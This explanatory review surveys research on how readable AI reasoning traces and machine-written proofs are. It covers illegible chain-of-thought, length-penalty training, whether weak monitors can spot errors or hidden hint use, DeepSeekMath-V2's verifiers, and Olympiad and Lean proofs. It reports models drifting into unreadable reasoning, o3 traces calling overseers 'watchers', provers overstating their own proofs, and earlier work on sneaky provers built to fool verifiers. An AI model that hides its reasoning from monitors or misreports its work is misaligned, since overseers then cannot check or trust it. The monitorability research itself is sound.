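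Every reasoning model tested except Claude sometimes wrote illegible passages. Jose describes those from R1, R1-Zero and QwQ as mixtures of nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters. The models' final answers were always coherent. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model as R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote such passages, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused them.

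The beginning of a trace was usually legible, but later parts were much more likely to be illegible. Harder questions also produced less legible traces. The two patterns may be related because models write more on harder questions. Jose suggests that a model starts by writing text similar to the ordinary text it learned from, and that each additional token can move it slightly further away.

To test whether QwQ used the illegible text, Jose cut off its traces at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and had the model answer immediately. Incorrect answers rose by 36%. He concluded that the illegible parts were useful to the model.

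The test doesn't quite support this conclusion, as a reader pointed out. Suppose the chunks of a trace score 2, 3, 7 and 4. Cutting at the 7 also removes the last chunk, which may contain the step that solves the problem. Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks and got similar results, but he still discarded everything after the cut. The test shows that something in the discarded text was useful, but that could have been its legible part.

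Jose also sampled QwQ 100 times on each question to test whether the legibility of a trace was related to its correctness. The average correlation was only 0.061, which is close to no relationship. Reasoning in illegible text didn't appear to work better than reasoning in plain language.

### Some of the garbling came from the host

R1's weights are public, so many companies can host it, and not all of them set it up equally well. Jose's requests for R1 went to a host called Targon. In 2026, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test for *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using the same code and grader but a different host, Novita. Both hosts apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision.

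| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (the repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The rest of the answers were partially correct. On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, with an average score of at least 7, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. nostalgebraist takes Novita's better accuracy as a sign that it was running the model more faithfully, but there was no official version to compare because DeepSeek no longer offered R1. A third host, Azure, often returned no final answer, apparently because the trace had used up the available length.

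Jose found the repeat convincing. He accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results for R1 and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He thought the results for QwQ were less sensitive to the host but wasn't sure.

A hosting fault could also cause the decline later in a trace. One badly chosen token can lead to others, and these errors can build up more in a longer trace. Neither researcher tested this.

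The grader may also be unreliable. Jose had heard that it gave high illegibility scores to some text that was difficult but legible. Another reader, who also had trouble reproducing the R1 results, found that grading models disagreed and that some text might have scored high because it contained Chinese words, even though they made sense in context.

The repeat covered only R1, so it doesn't show whether the other models' traces were garbled for the same reason. Neither Jose nor nostalgebraist tested a model released in 2026, so their results don't show how newer models write. Some reports of unreadable reasoning don't depend on an outside host, though. DeepSeek saw mixed languages and poor readability in its own training runs, and OpenAI's 2024 prover became unintelligible in OpenAI's own experiment.

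### Why answer-only training might make text unreadable

The simplest explanation is that an answer grader doesn't reward the prover for staying readable. The best evidence is DeepSeek's test of the language bonus. The developers changed nothing but the reward, and the model began mixing languages only when it was trained without the bonus. The lack of a reward explains why nothing stopped the drift, but not why the text drifted or what it drifted towards.

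The Claude models show that strong reasoning models can write legible traces, but they don't show that this happens by default. Jose notes that the Claude models may have had less of this kind of reinforcement learning than other leading models. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's training put considerable pressure on the text of the traces themselves.

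Another possibility is that strange text is a compact code that helps the model reason. A few odd words seem to have a stable meaning. Jose cites traces from OpenAI's o3 in which "watchers" refers to the people overseeing the model, although much of the surrounding text remains hard to interpret. Programming accuracy fell slightly with DeepSeek's language bonus, which would also fit a small benefit from mixing languages.

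But if the shorthand were better than ordinary language, traces that used more of it should be correct more often. Jose took 100 samples per question and found almost no such relationship. The reader who questioned the grader found that QwQ was more often correct when given its less legible traces, but the difference disappeared after accounting for length. R1 was more accurate on the host where its text was more legible. Jose replied that illegible text could still help a model more than no text, even if legible text would help more. nostalgebraist agreed that the repeat did not rule this out.

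**Leftovers of training.** Training reinforces every token in a successful output, so useless text can spread along with the useful steps. Jose favors a version in which some odd tokens contain no reasoning but still prompt the model to take its next step. He cites research in which training on only the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain sometimes worked better than training on all of them. If a few such tokens produce most of the improvement, training may do little to shape the words around them.

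Caleb Biddulph, whose earlier post introduced the idea of leftover reasoning, replied that removing such text might hurt accuracy even if the text was useless. In his own experiment, a model trained to judge loan applications scored 99.5% with its usual reasoning and 81.3% when it had to answer immediately. He thinks the reasoning contributed little and accuracy fell because its absence disrupted the model. The drop in QwQ's accuracy could have the same cause.

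A better test would remove only the illegible words, train the model on the shortened traces until it adapted to them, and measure its accuracy. If the words were leftovers, accuracy should recover. One reader gave 90% odds that the loss would be no more than 3% for any of the models Jose had studied. Jose expected a larger loss for traces as garbled as o3's, but he had not run the experiment.

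## 2025 to 2026: shorter reasoning and what a weaker reader loses

Long reasoning traces are slow and expensive to generate because each token takes time and computing power. At a hypothetical speed of 100 tokens a second, R1's average of 8,793 tokens on the 2024 competition problems would take about 88 seconds, and GPT-4o's 711 tokens would take about 7. The experiments on training formulas suggest that some of this text doesn't help, and during 2025 many developers trained models to reach answers in fewer tokens.

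### Rewarding shorter reasoning

A common method keeps the answer grader and adds a length term to the reward. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several versions. The simplest compares a model's solutions to the same problem and always rewards shorter correct ones more than longer correct ones. Others penalize long responses more gently, so that the model can still reason as long as hard questions require, or adjust the penalty as the model's accuracy changes. Another survey, *Stop Overthinking* (2025), lists Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, among the models trained with a length penalty.

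Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow a length set by the user. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for their first version, L1-Exact, was

correct − 0.0003 × |target − length|,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction loses 0.3. One that misses it by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

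L1-Exact loses reward for finishing early, even when it could solve the problem in fewer tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained it further to treat the target as a maximum. The reward for this version, L1-Max, was

correct × (α × (target − length) + 0.5),

with the part in the outer brackets limited to values between 0 and 1. The table gives the rewards for right answers of different lengths when the target is 2,000 tokens. It assumes that α is 0.0003 in both formulas, although the paper states this value only for the first.

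| Length of a right answer | L1-Exact reward | L1-Max reward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Suppose these four answers formed one group in GRPO, the algorithm that compares each output with the group's average. The L1-Max rewards average about 0.61, so training would make the two longer answers less likely, even though both are right. A grader that checked only the answers would have given all four the same reward, leaving the model unchanged. With the length term, training keeps shortening the model's answers to problems it can already solve.

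Shortening the reasoning reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. L1-Exact scored about 1% below a copy of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without length targets. L1-Max matched that copy, sometimes with half as many tokens as L1-Exact. Both versions still solved more problems when they had more tokens.

Other developers adopted the method, including the Korean company Naver. Its *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) cites the expense of running reasoning models as a reason to control the length of their reasoning. Naver used the L1-Exact reward for about 300 training steps and then the L1-Max reward for about 100, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

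### What the model can leave out

Both L1 formulas count tokens regardless of their content. In the example of the hall with 23 rows of 17 seats, a model could replace "23 × 17 = 391, and 391 − 15 = 376" with "376" and receive at least as high a reward from L1-Max, if it could do the calculation without writing it down. If dropping a step led to wrong answers, the model would lose the whole reward. Training should therefore keep only the steps that the model needs, even when a reader needs others.

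The L1 model's traces partly fit this expectation. Aggarwal and Welleck counted words associated with different kinds of reasoning and adjusted the counts for length. Words for checking and self-correction were about half as frequent in 512-token outputs as in 4,096-token ones. Words that introduce conclusions were also much rarer in the shorter outputs.

The worked solution shrank along with the trace, and in short outputs it was often just the final answer, so a reader couldn't use it to fill in steps missing from the trace. Aggarwal and Welleck measured accuracy and length but did not test whether another model or a person could follow the shorter text.

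### Giving a weaker model part of the trace

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested how much of a reasoning model's trace a weaker model could use. They collected 84,396 traces by giving 7,033 problems to each of 12 openly available reasoning models. The problems came from MATH, GPQA and the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

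The researchers cut the traces that led to right answers at every third sentence. They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, progressively longer openings of these traces, and the models had to continue from there to an answer. Without help, these models solved 20% to 27% of the problems in each set. The researchers call a trace's usefulness to the weaker model its transfer utility and measure it in two ways.

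First-order transfer utility is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cutting points. It is high when even an early part of the trace helps the weaker model find the answer.

Second-order transfer utility describes how evenly the help is spread. For each problem, the researchers find the point at which the weaker model first answers correctly. If these points are scattered evenly along the traces, the score is 100%. If they all fall at the same place, it is 0%. The formula is

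−Σ h(x) log h(x) / log n,

where h(x) is the share of solved problems that the weaker model first solved at point x, and n is the number of points.

In the invented example below, a weaker model receives five portions of the traces for ten problems. Once it solves a problem, it also solves it with every later portion.

| What the traces do | Right at 20% | At 40% | At 60% | At 80% | At 100% | First-order | Second-order |
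|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add useful steps throughout | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 60% | 100% |
| Leave most of the work to the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 36% | 31% |
| Give the answer at the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

In the middle row, the weaker model first solves two problems at the 20% point and eight at the end. The second-order score is therefore −(0.2 log 0.2 + 0.8 log 0.8) / log 5, or about 31%. The researchers wanted this score as well because a trace that opens with "the answer is 5", as in the bottom row, gets the maximum score on the first-order measure without explaining anything.

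### The most accurate model ranked near the bottom

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12 but came 11th in first-order transfer utility. The table compares it with five others. The accuracies, token counts and repetition figures are averages over the three sets of problems. A sentence counts as repeated if a program that compares sentences rates its meaning as very close to that of an earlier one.

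| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | Repeated sentences | First-order rank | Second-order rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1,462 | 7% | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 31% | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4,767 | 22% | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 960 | 14% | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 18% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 686 | 10% | 7 | 2 |

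Gemma-3-12B wrote about an eighth as much as OpenReasoning-32B, and its traces helped the weaker models less. Across the models and problem sets, longer traces tended to have higher first-order scores (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 means identical rankings) and, more consistently, lower second-order scores (−0.91).

More accurate models tended to have lower first-order scores, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking third in accuracy and first in transfer. Magistral-Small ranked near the middle in accuracy and last in transfer.

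Roytburg and colleagues report a narrow uncertainty range for the correlation, from −0.42 to −0.36. They calculated this range by resampling traces from the same 12 models, so a different selection of models could give a correlation well outside it.

The token limit may also have affected the result. Each model had 8,192 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. OpenReasoning-32B, a wordy model with useful traces, averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and got only 29% right, compared with 81% on MATH. It probably ran out of tokens on some GPQA questions. If so, its score understates its accuracy, which would exaggerate the conflict between accuracy and usefulness.

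### Length and early answers

Because the researchers cut each trace at percentages of its length, longer traces gave the weaker models more text. Half of an average OpenReasoning-32B trace is about 2,860 tokens, while half of one by Gemma-3-12B is about 340. To check how much this mattered, they removed the part of each first-order score that length predicted. The resulting ranking still resembled the original, with a correlation of 0.73 over all three problem sets. For MATH alone, the correlation was 0.41, which could be due to chance with only 12 models.

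Length alone doesn't explain the differences in first-order scores on MATH. QwQ-32B averaged 1,311 tokens and had a first-order score of 53%, while a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs averaged 1,318 tokens and had a score of 41%. But QwQ-32B solved only 40% of the MATH problems in this test, while the other model solved 79%, so QwQ-32B's correct traces may have come from easier problems.

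A trace could also score well by revealing the answer early, so the researchers recalculated the first-order scores using only the part of each trace before the answer appeared.

| First-order rank without portions that state the answer | MATH | GPQA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReasoning-32B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 12 | 8 |

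Kimi-K2-Thinking had been first or second on every set, so stating the answer early seems to explain much of its lead. DeepSeek-R1, which was about as accurate, stayed near the top, so it is better evidence that a fairly accurate model can write steps a weaker one can use. The program that detected answers made some mistakes, so the exact ranks are less certain than the general pattern.

Traces that ended in wrong answers were much less helpful overall, but weaker models recovered the right answer from them more often when they came from a model whose correct traces were also useful. Ranking the models by their wrong traces gave a similar order to ranking them by their correct ones, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.81. If the weaker models had simply copied what they read, the models with the most useful correct traces should have misled them most when wrong, so something in the traces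 besides the final answer must have been useful.

### Can a weaker model find the mistakes?

The researchers tested whether a weak monitor could judge if a trace was correct, which is a different task from continuing a correct trace. They gave the monitor a problem and a whole trace, and asked whether all the reasoning was right. Some of the wrong traces contained the models' own mistakes, on problems that most of the 12 models had failed. For the others, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert an error into a correct trace and carry it through to a wrong answer.

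On MATH, Phi-3-Mini was better at judging traces from models with high first-order scores. The errors it flagged in those traces were more often real, with a correlation of 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for the models' own errors. After controlling for length, the correlations fell to 0.84 and 0.48, so length may account for a good part of the second result.

When the models made their own mistakes on MATH, Phi-3-Mini caught 81% of the wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1, 73% from Kimi-K2-Thinking, and only 35% from GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B made fewer mistakes than the others, but its mistakes were harder for this monitor to detect.

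The relationship was weaker on the other sets. With inserted errors on the LSAT, Phi-3-Mini had a lower false-alarm rate on traces from high-scoring models but did not catch more of the errors. On GPQA, it barely beat chance at telling right traces from wrong, and no benefit remained after controlling for length. The researchers suggest that a monitor can redo a calculation or a logical step from the text, but can't judge a claim about chemistry without knowing the relevant facts, even if the trace writes out every step of the inference.

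A monitor may also be too weak to benefit. Llama-3.2-1B did no better than chance on MATH, and it caught fewer inserted errors in traces from the models that scored well on transfer.

These results come from comparing finished models that differ in size, training data and much else. Roytburg and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS-120B's condensed traces to training for efficiency, but they did not compare one model before and after training with a length penalty. They also did not test human readers. Someone who could solve the problem unaided might lose little from a terse trace, as the people in the 2024 test lost little from the initial model's short solutions.

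Existing reward models seem unlikely to correct the problem. The researchers scored traces with two reward models that judge a whole text and one that judges individual steps. On the 1,761 problems that all 12 models solved, the scores barely correlated with first-order transfer utility (−0.09 to −0.05). One reward model's scores did correlate with second-order transfer utility (0.44), but shorter traces usually had higher second-order utility, so that model may simply have been giving higher scores to short traces. Several newer reward models also scored short arithmetic solutions above wordy ones.

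### When room for longer reasoning makes monitoring harder

So far, longer traces have mostly been more useful, but Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found the opposite in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems, with maximum response lengths of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens.

They then measured how well a larger model could monitor the traces. In most of the tests, they added a hint to a question and checked whether the monitor could detect the hint's influence from the trace. The score multiplies two rates: how often the monitor detects an influence that is there, and how often it correctly reports no influence. A monitor that was right 60% of the time on each would score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and one that flipped a coin would score 0.25.

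| Maximum length in training | Average score | Mathematics | Programming | Science | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The model with the loosest length limit was slightly more accurate but the hardest to monitor. Xiong and colleagues think that a loose limit encourages diffuse or repetitive reasoning, while a tight one favors concise and perhaps more informative traces, but they did not test this. The experiment also used only one small model and one set of training problems, and several scores are close to what a coin flip would achieve.

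Unlike L1-Max's reward, a plain maximum length gives a correct response no bonus for being shorter than the limit. If a 2,000-token explanation fits, the model isn't rewarded for cutting it to 500. A moderate limit could therefore remove rambling without removing the steps a reader needs.

The length allowed in training is also separate from the length a trained model uses on a given question. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI varied the length used on a question, and Xiong and colleagues cite their work as identifying reasoning length as an important factor. Training with a looser limit could make a model harder to monitor, even if that model is easier to monitor when it reasons for longer on a particular question.

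Problem difficulty complicates any comparison between long and short traces. Models tend to write more on harder problems, and Xiong and colleagues found that traces on harder problems were also less monitorable, with scores on a set of logic puzzles falling as the puzzles grew larger. They suggest that a model may rely on a hint without saying so when a problem is beyond its ability. Long traces could therefore look hard to monitor because they came from harder problems. A fair test would compare long and short traces by the same model on the same problem.

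### Missing steps and repeated steps

A trace can be long because it repeats itself or because it includes steps that a weaker reader needs, such as the partial products in the proof that 8051 is 83 × 97. Training could remove the repetition, which might help the weaker reader, or the needed steps, which would harm them.

This could explain why the evidence on length is mixed. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces were among the most useful to the weaker models on the original first-order measure, although nearly a third of their sentences repeated earlier ones. On that task, the useful steps apparently outweighed the repetition. But a monitor searching a whole trace for a mistake has to check every repeated passage too, and the repetition may distract it from the line containing the mistake.

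*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* cites Arike and colleagues (2026), who studied how the information given to monitors affects their ability to detect sabotage, as evidence that wordy traces make weak models worse at oversight. The paper's own results show a similar pattern on one set of problems, GPQA. A 7-billion-parameter monitor caught 41% of the errors inserted into traces by Gemma-3-27B, which averaged 766 tokens, but only 9% of those inserted into traces by Kimi-K2-Thinking, which averaged 4,987. The monitor was only slightly better than chance overall on GPQA, so this is weak evidence about length. The pattern was reversed on MATH, where the monitor could check more of the steps itself.

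A penalty on total length doesn't distinguish a useful intermediate result from a repeated sentence. In *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025), Hong and colleagues proposed penalizing redundancy instead. This should do less harm to a reader who needs every step, though a crude measure of redundancy might count necessary restatements as waste, such as the restated facts in the solutions about Shawna's father. A redundancy penalty also doesn't reward the model for adding a step it had skipped. For that, the reward has to depend on whether the written steps justify the answer.

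## 2025 to 2026: grading the written proof instead of the answer

Proofs need a reward of this kind because a correct conclusion is poor evidence of a correct argument. Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students, is about covering a triangular grid of points with n lines, where n is at least 3. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to either axis or to the line x + y = 0, and contestants must find how many of the n lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n. Someone could find these numbers by experimenting with the smallest grid and guess that they hold for larger ones. An answer grader would give this guess full marks, even though nearly all the difficulty is in proving it.

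Other problems state the conclusion in advance. If the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every positive whole number n, all attempts end in the same claim, so a grader can't tell them apart by comparing endings. The three invented proofs below all reach this conclusion without arithmetic mistakes.

| Proof | Likely score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| n² + n = n(n + 1). Of two neighboring whole numbers, one is even, so their product is even. | 1 | Every step has a justification |
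| n² + n = n(n + 1), which is even. | 0.5 | The idea is right, but the reason is missing |
| For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the results are 2, 6, 12 and 20. These are even, so the result always is. | 0 | Four examples don't cover n = 5 |

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs, using a three-level grading scale. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap scores 0. They report that models trained only on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs and often accept flawed proofs as valid.

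### Checking that the reported faults are real

The verifier in this work is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and then gives a score. To train it, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. That model tended to write concise proofs with mistakes, so they prompted it to revise its work over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. As long as the verifier's analysis was in the required format, its reward was

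1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

If the expert gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the reward was 0.5.

This formula rewards the verifier only for its final score, much as an answer grader rewards a prover only for its final answer. The verifier could correctly give the second proof in the table 0.5 while reporting an algebra mistake that isn't there, and still earn the full reward. A prover that used this feedback would try to fix the wrong thing.

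Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the analyses too, and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so if the analysis with the imaginary algebra mistake gets a rating of 0, the verifier's reward is also 0. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, a meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to satisfy one, so the analyses may have improved less than their ratings did.

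The meta-verifier examines faults the verifier reports, so a fault the verifier overlooks can escape both. Running the verifier repeatedly reduces this risk. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of catching a subtle gap, at least one of 16 readings would catch it about 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97. Repeated readings by one model probably miss some of the same faults, so the real benefit would be smaller.

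The researchers labeled new proofs automatically by analyzing each one repeatedly. A proof received a low score if enough analyses reported faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, and a score of 1 if none of the analyses found a genuine fault. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

### Rewarding the prover for admitting a gap

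When Shao and colleagues asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They made this assessment part of the reward. For a response in the required format, the reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score.

The verifier assigns the proof score. The assessment score is highest when the prover's score for its own proof matches the verifier's, and it also depends on the meta-verifier's rating of the prover's analysis. The table gives the largest possible reward in each case.

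| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Largest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover whose proof has a gap gains 0.12 in reward by reporting the gap instead of claiming the proof is perfect, and another 0.38 by filling it. Its best strategy is therefore to look for gaps before it finishes and fill as many as it can.

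Unlike the 2024 work, DeepSeekMath-V2 doesn't train a sneaky prover to fool its verifier. The verifier gets harder proofs to grade only because the improving prover makes subtler accidental mistakes, so the results don't show how well the verifier would catch deliberate ones.

The verifier is also much more capable than the small one used in 2024. The prover starts from the verifier's trained weights, and the final model both writes and checks proofs. Such a verifier might accept leaps in reasoning that most people couldn't follow, as the 2024 verifier that was the same size as its prover may have done.

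The scoring instructions discourage such leaps. Omitted details lower the score, and a proof that relies on a result from a published paper must prove that result too. Shao and colleagues also prompted the prover for a solution that is "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow". These instructions should make proofs longer, but they did not report proof lengths or compare how easily people could read proofs from before and after training.

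### The competition results

For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It revised the most promising proofs in response to the faults reported in the analyses, stopping after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians then graded the best proof for each problem.

The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On China's 2024 national olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. Both results were good enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

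These grades are good evidence that the proofs were valid, since people awarded them. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a separate set of 91 problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs and DeepSeek's prover had been trained to satisfy such a verifier.

When the model failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real faults in its proof when assessing it. This could help a reader more than a slightly better proof with no warning, because the reader would know where to look for errors.

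### What a gap demands of the reader

Many mistakes in the 2024 arithmetic solutions were false lines, such as 5 × 9 = 36, that a reader could find by checking them. Checking each line this way doesn't reveal a missing case. Every calculation in the third proof about n² + n is correct, so a reader who checks only the calculations will accept it. To reject it, the reader has to ask which cases the four examples don't cover.

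A checkable proof therefore has to include more than calculations. A claim about every n needs a reason that works for every n. If the proof splits the problem into cases, it must be clear that the cases cover every possibility. The proof also has to identify the outside results it relies on, so that a reader can look them up or ask for a proof.

A proof can also explain too much. Most people need no proof that one of two consecutive whole numbers is even, and spelling out every such fact can make the main idea hard to find. A verifier that penalizes only omissions will not discourage this excess detail.

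### Two sets of Olympiad proofs

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved the first five IMO problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Official IMO coordinators graded the proofs by DeepMind's model, Gemini Deep Think. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its experimental model's proofs. The two models' proofs read very differently despite the equal scores.

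In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025), Gemini's proof of the sunny lines problem begins by restating the task, naming the set of points to cover, and repeating the definition of a sunny line. The provers of 2024 similarly learned to restate facts before using them. Google DeepMind (2025) quotes IMO president Gregor Dolinar as saying that the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

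The most detailed comparison is in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025), written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. On the geometry problem, Gemini gave the kind of argument the problem's creators presumably had in mind. OpenAI's model turned the figure into more than 300 lines of algebra. Its proofs of two other problems were also considerably longer and less well organized than Gemini's. Marcus and Davis thought Gemini's prose was sometimes wordy but could go into a textbook with little editing. They compared OpenAI's proofs to an informal talk by someone who keeps muttering reassurances to himself.

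The sentences in OpenAI's proofs are nevertheless short. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* described the writing as much more concise than usual for a language model, with most sentences grammatically incomplete. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Alexander Wei of OpenAI apologized for the "distinct style" when he published the proofs. The model shortened its sentences but not the proof as a whole, so a reader had to follow more steps with less help on each.

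A proof can take a natural approach and still be badly written. One commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* read both models' proofs of three problems and thought they would probably all get full marks, although one of OpenAI's was roundabout. On the sunny lines problem, this commenter found OpenAI's approach more natural and Gemini's less intuitive but much neater. Another reader wasn't convinced that Gemini's approach was neater overall, but liked the general result it proved along the way, which dealt with the awkward case of two sunny lines.

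Marcus and Davis saw no reason to deduct points for the clipped style of OpenAI's proofs, since Olympiad graders also accept untidy proofs from students. Graders mark proofs on whether they are valid and complete, so a model trained to earn higher marks could keep writing in that style.

Some readers attributed that style to heavy reinforcement learning, or to habits carried over from the model's reasoning traces. Neither company described its training in enough detail to test these ideas, but DeepMind said that it gave Gemini a curated collection of high-quality solutions, which may have served as examples of good writing.

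### Proofs that a computer can check

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) points out that a research proof is hard to judge without expert review. Experts have limited time, but formal proof checkers can take over part of the work. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which a user writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic and results already proved. Like the hand-written program that checked greatest common divisors, this checker is designed to reject every invalid proof.

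Lean rejects a proof with a missing step unless the user marks the step as unfinished by typing the word "sorry". Quartz (2026) notes that the Lean code OpenAI published in August 2026 for ten research results contained no "sorry" markers.

Filling every gap usually makes a proof longer. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary text it translates. In 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured it for three texts, compressing the files first so that long names and repeated words would matter less, and got about four.

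Wiedijk measured formal proofs written by people, and AI systems may write longer ones. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Justin Asher remarked, without giving measurements, that automated provers all seemed to write very long Lean solutions, and asked how much shorter a skilled person could make them.

Formal proofs can also be very short, because Lean can do some of the work itself. It can check the answer to the earlier problem about seats in a hall from one line:

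`example : 23 * 17 - 15 = 376 := rfl`

The word "rfl" makes Lean calculate the left side and confirm that it equals the right. The line is a complete proof, but it gives a person no partial products to check.

Lean checks every step, but training a prover only on Lean's verdict would do little to make its proofs readable. Lean checks a long proof as reliably as a short one, accepts unnecessary steps if they are valid, and doesn't need a sentence explaining the main idea. A verifier that reads the steps will therefore favor readable text only if some of what helps people follow a proof also helps the verifier check it.

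A person also has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one. If someone leaves a condition out of the formal statement, Lean may correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so checking it is less work than checking every step, but the person has to understand both the mathematics and the code.

### When the paper and the code differ

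One option is to publish an ordinary proof for people along with a Lean proof for a computer to check. Ken Ono, the founding mathematician of the startup Axiom, describes this as the company's aim in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). However, the Lean check supports the written argument only if both texts contain the same proof.

This became a practical problem after OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

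If the written proof doesn't match the Lean code, the paper may contain a mistake even if the theorem is true. A reader who gets stuck on a line of the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it. The reader can turn to the code, but may find a different argument there.

### Reading the 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. The model produced most results with one fixed procedure, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for each.

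Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but it is unclear what the published share of 42% measures. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gets about 42% by dividing 300 formalized main results by 719 manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives 42% as the share of main results. If each of the 372 families has one main result, 300 would be about 81% of them. Techno-Science also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

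Early reports from mathematicians suggest that some of the papers are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who tried to read the paper solving one of his favorite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He had good reason to persist and presumably knew the background, so lack of expertise is unlikely to explain his trouble.

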